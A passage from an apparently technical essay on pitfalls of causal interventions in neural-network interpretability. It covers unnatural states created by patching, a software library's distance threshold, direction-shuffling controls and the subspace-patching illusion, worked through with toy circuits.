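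Patching in both directions and removing components in groups can reveal compensation. Researchers who know which components might respond can also hold them at their original values, as Kamath and colleagues did with the attention patterns of heads they weren't steering.

### States the network never visits

Interventions often combine values from different runs into a state the network may never produce itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with natural states that fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural states, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They prove that some combination of this kind falls outside the natural states unless those states fill a box aligned with the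 axes. They also found that three common intervention methods moved the activity of real models away from its usual distribution.

The departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit that assigns an input to class A if its score is above zero. They took a state from class B and added the average difference between the two classes. The score rose from 0 to 0.5, as it would if this difference captured what distinguishes the classes, but the whole increase came from a hidden unit that is never active for a real member of class A.

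They suggest moving an edited state back to the nearest mixture of natural states, which removes the false effect in this example. But this isn't a reliable safeguard. The nearest mixture here is the average of the two class A states, and the circuit gives that average a score of 0, so it doesn't count as class A either. Replacing a state or a gate with its average can therefore also create an unnatural state.

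An edit may also seem harmless in one context and change the output in another. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in several contexts and reporting how far the edited states depart from natural ones. The push that produced a "yes" from Gemma before the chakras conversation and a "no" after it shows why the choice of contexts matters. Grant and colleagues also trained the search for editable directions to stay closer to natural states. The edits remained accurate and departed less from the usual distribution, but they say a hidden path could still be active.

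*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, automates part of the check. It measures how far a patched activation lies from the average natural one, adjusting for how much each direction normally varies, and flags distances above 2. But under the published formula, an ordinary activation with 768 independent directions has a distance of about 28, because small deviations in many directions add up. It would be safer to set the threshold from the distances of natural activations.

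Another control keeps the size of an edit but changes its direction. Kousar and Zia replaced the output of L2B4, an attention block in MambaVision, with an average. Accuracy fell by 1.13 percentage points, more than for any other block. They then made an equally large change at the same place, shuffled across channels so that it no longer matched what the block had computed, and accuracy fell by 1.29 points. The block had seemed important mainly because the network is sensitive to any change there. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes a gradual version of this control, which replaces a successful patch with vectors of the same length that are less and less similar to it.

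In the phonebook experiment, the swapped gates are more natural than the multiplied ones because they come from a nearly identical prompt. The near-perfect accuracy with multiplied gates shows what Mamba's gates could do if they received the right information, but it is weaker evidence of the values they take in ordinary use.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Researchers often edit a single direction in a network's activity instead of a whole state. Grant and colleagues cite work by Makelov and colleagues (2023) on how such an edit can succeed through a dormant path, one that doesn't vary across ordinary inputs.

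A network with three hidden units shows how editing a hidden state can mislead us. For an input x, let h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and let the output be 2h₂ + h₃. The output is always x, and only h₃ carries it, because the output doesn't depend on h₁ and h₂ never changes. Now take a run with x = −1 and edit the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, so that their sum matches a run with x = +1. The sum has to rise from −1 to +1, so each unit rises by 1. The output becomes 2 × 1 − 1 = +1, as if we had changed the input. We might conclude that the direction carries x to the output. But the sum differs between the two runs only because of h₁, and the edit changes the output only by raising h₂, which is 0 in every unedited run.

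Patching the units separately exposes the problem. Replacing h₁ or h₂ alone leaves the output unchanged, while replacing h₃ alone changes it from −1 to +1. In a larger network, the equivalent check is to split the edited direction into a part that affects the next layer and a part that doesn't, and then patch only the part that does.

Researchers disagree about whether such cases are illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations most researchers would accept can also meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion, and that the illusions found in practice came from the way the edits were trained and tested. Any direction can have one part that affects later layers and another that doesn't, so finding both is not enough to reject an explanation. It matters more whether the part that affects later layers also varies in ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues treat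 the dormant path as another unnatural state, because any movement along a direction that normally stays constant takes the network outside its usual range.

The two-by-two test gives claims about modulation some protection against dormant paths. In the example, the edit adds 2 to the output whatever the value of h₃, so it doesn't change the effect of h₃, and the test gives 0. A dormant path that multiplied the signal would still pass the test, so a researcher also needs to check that the path is active in the unedited network.
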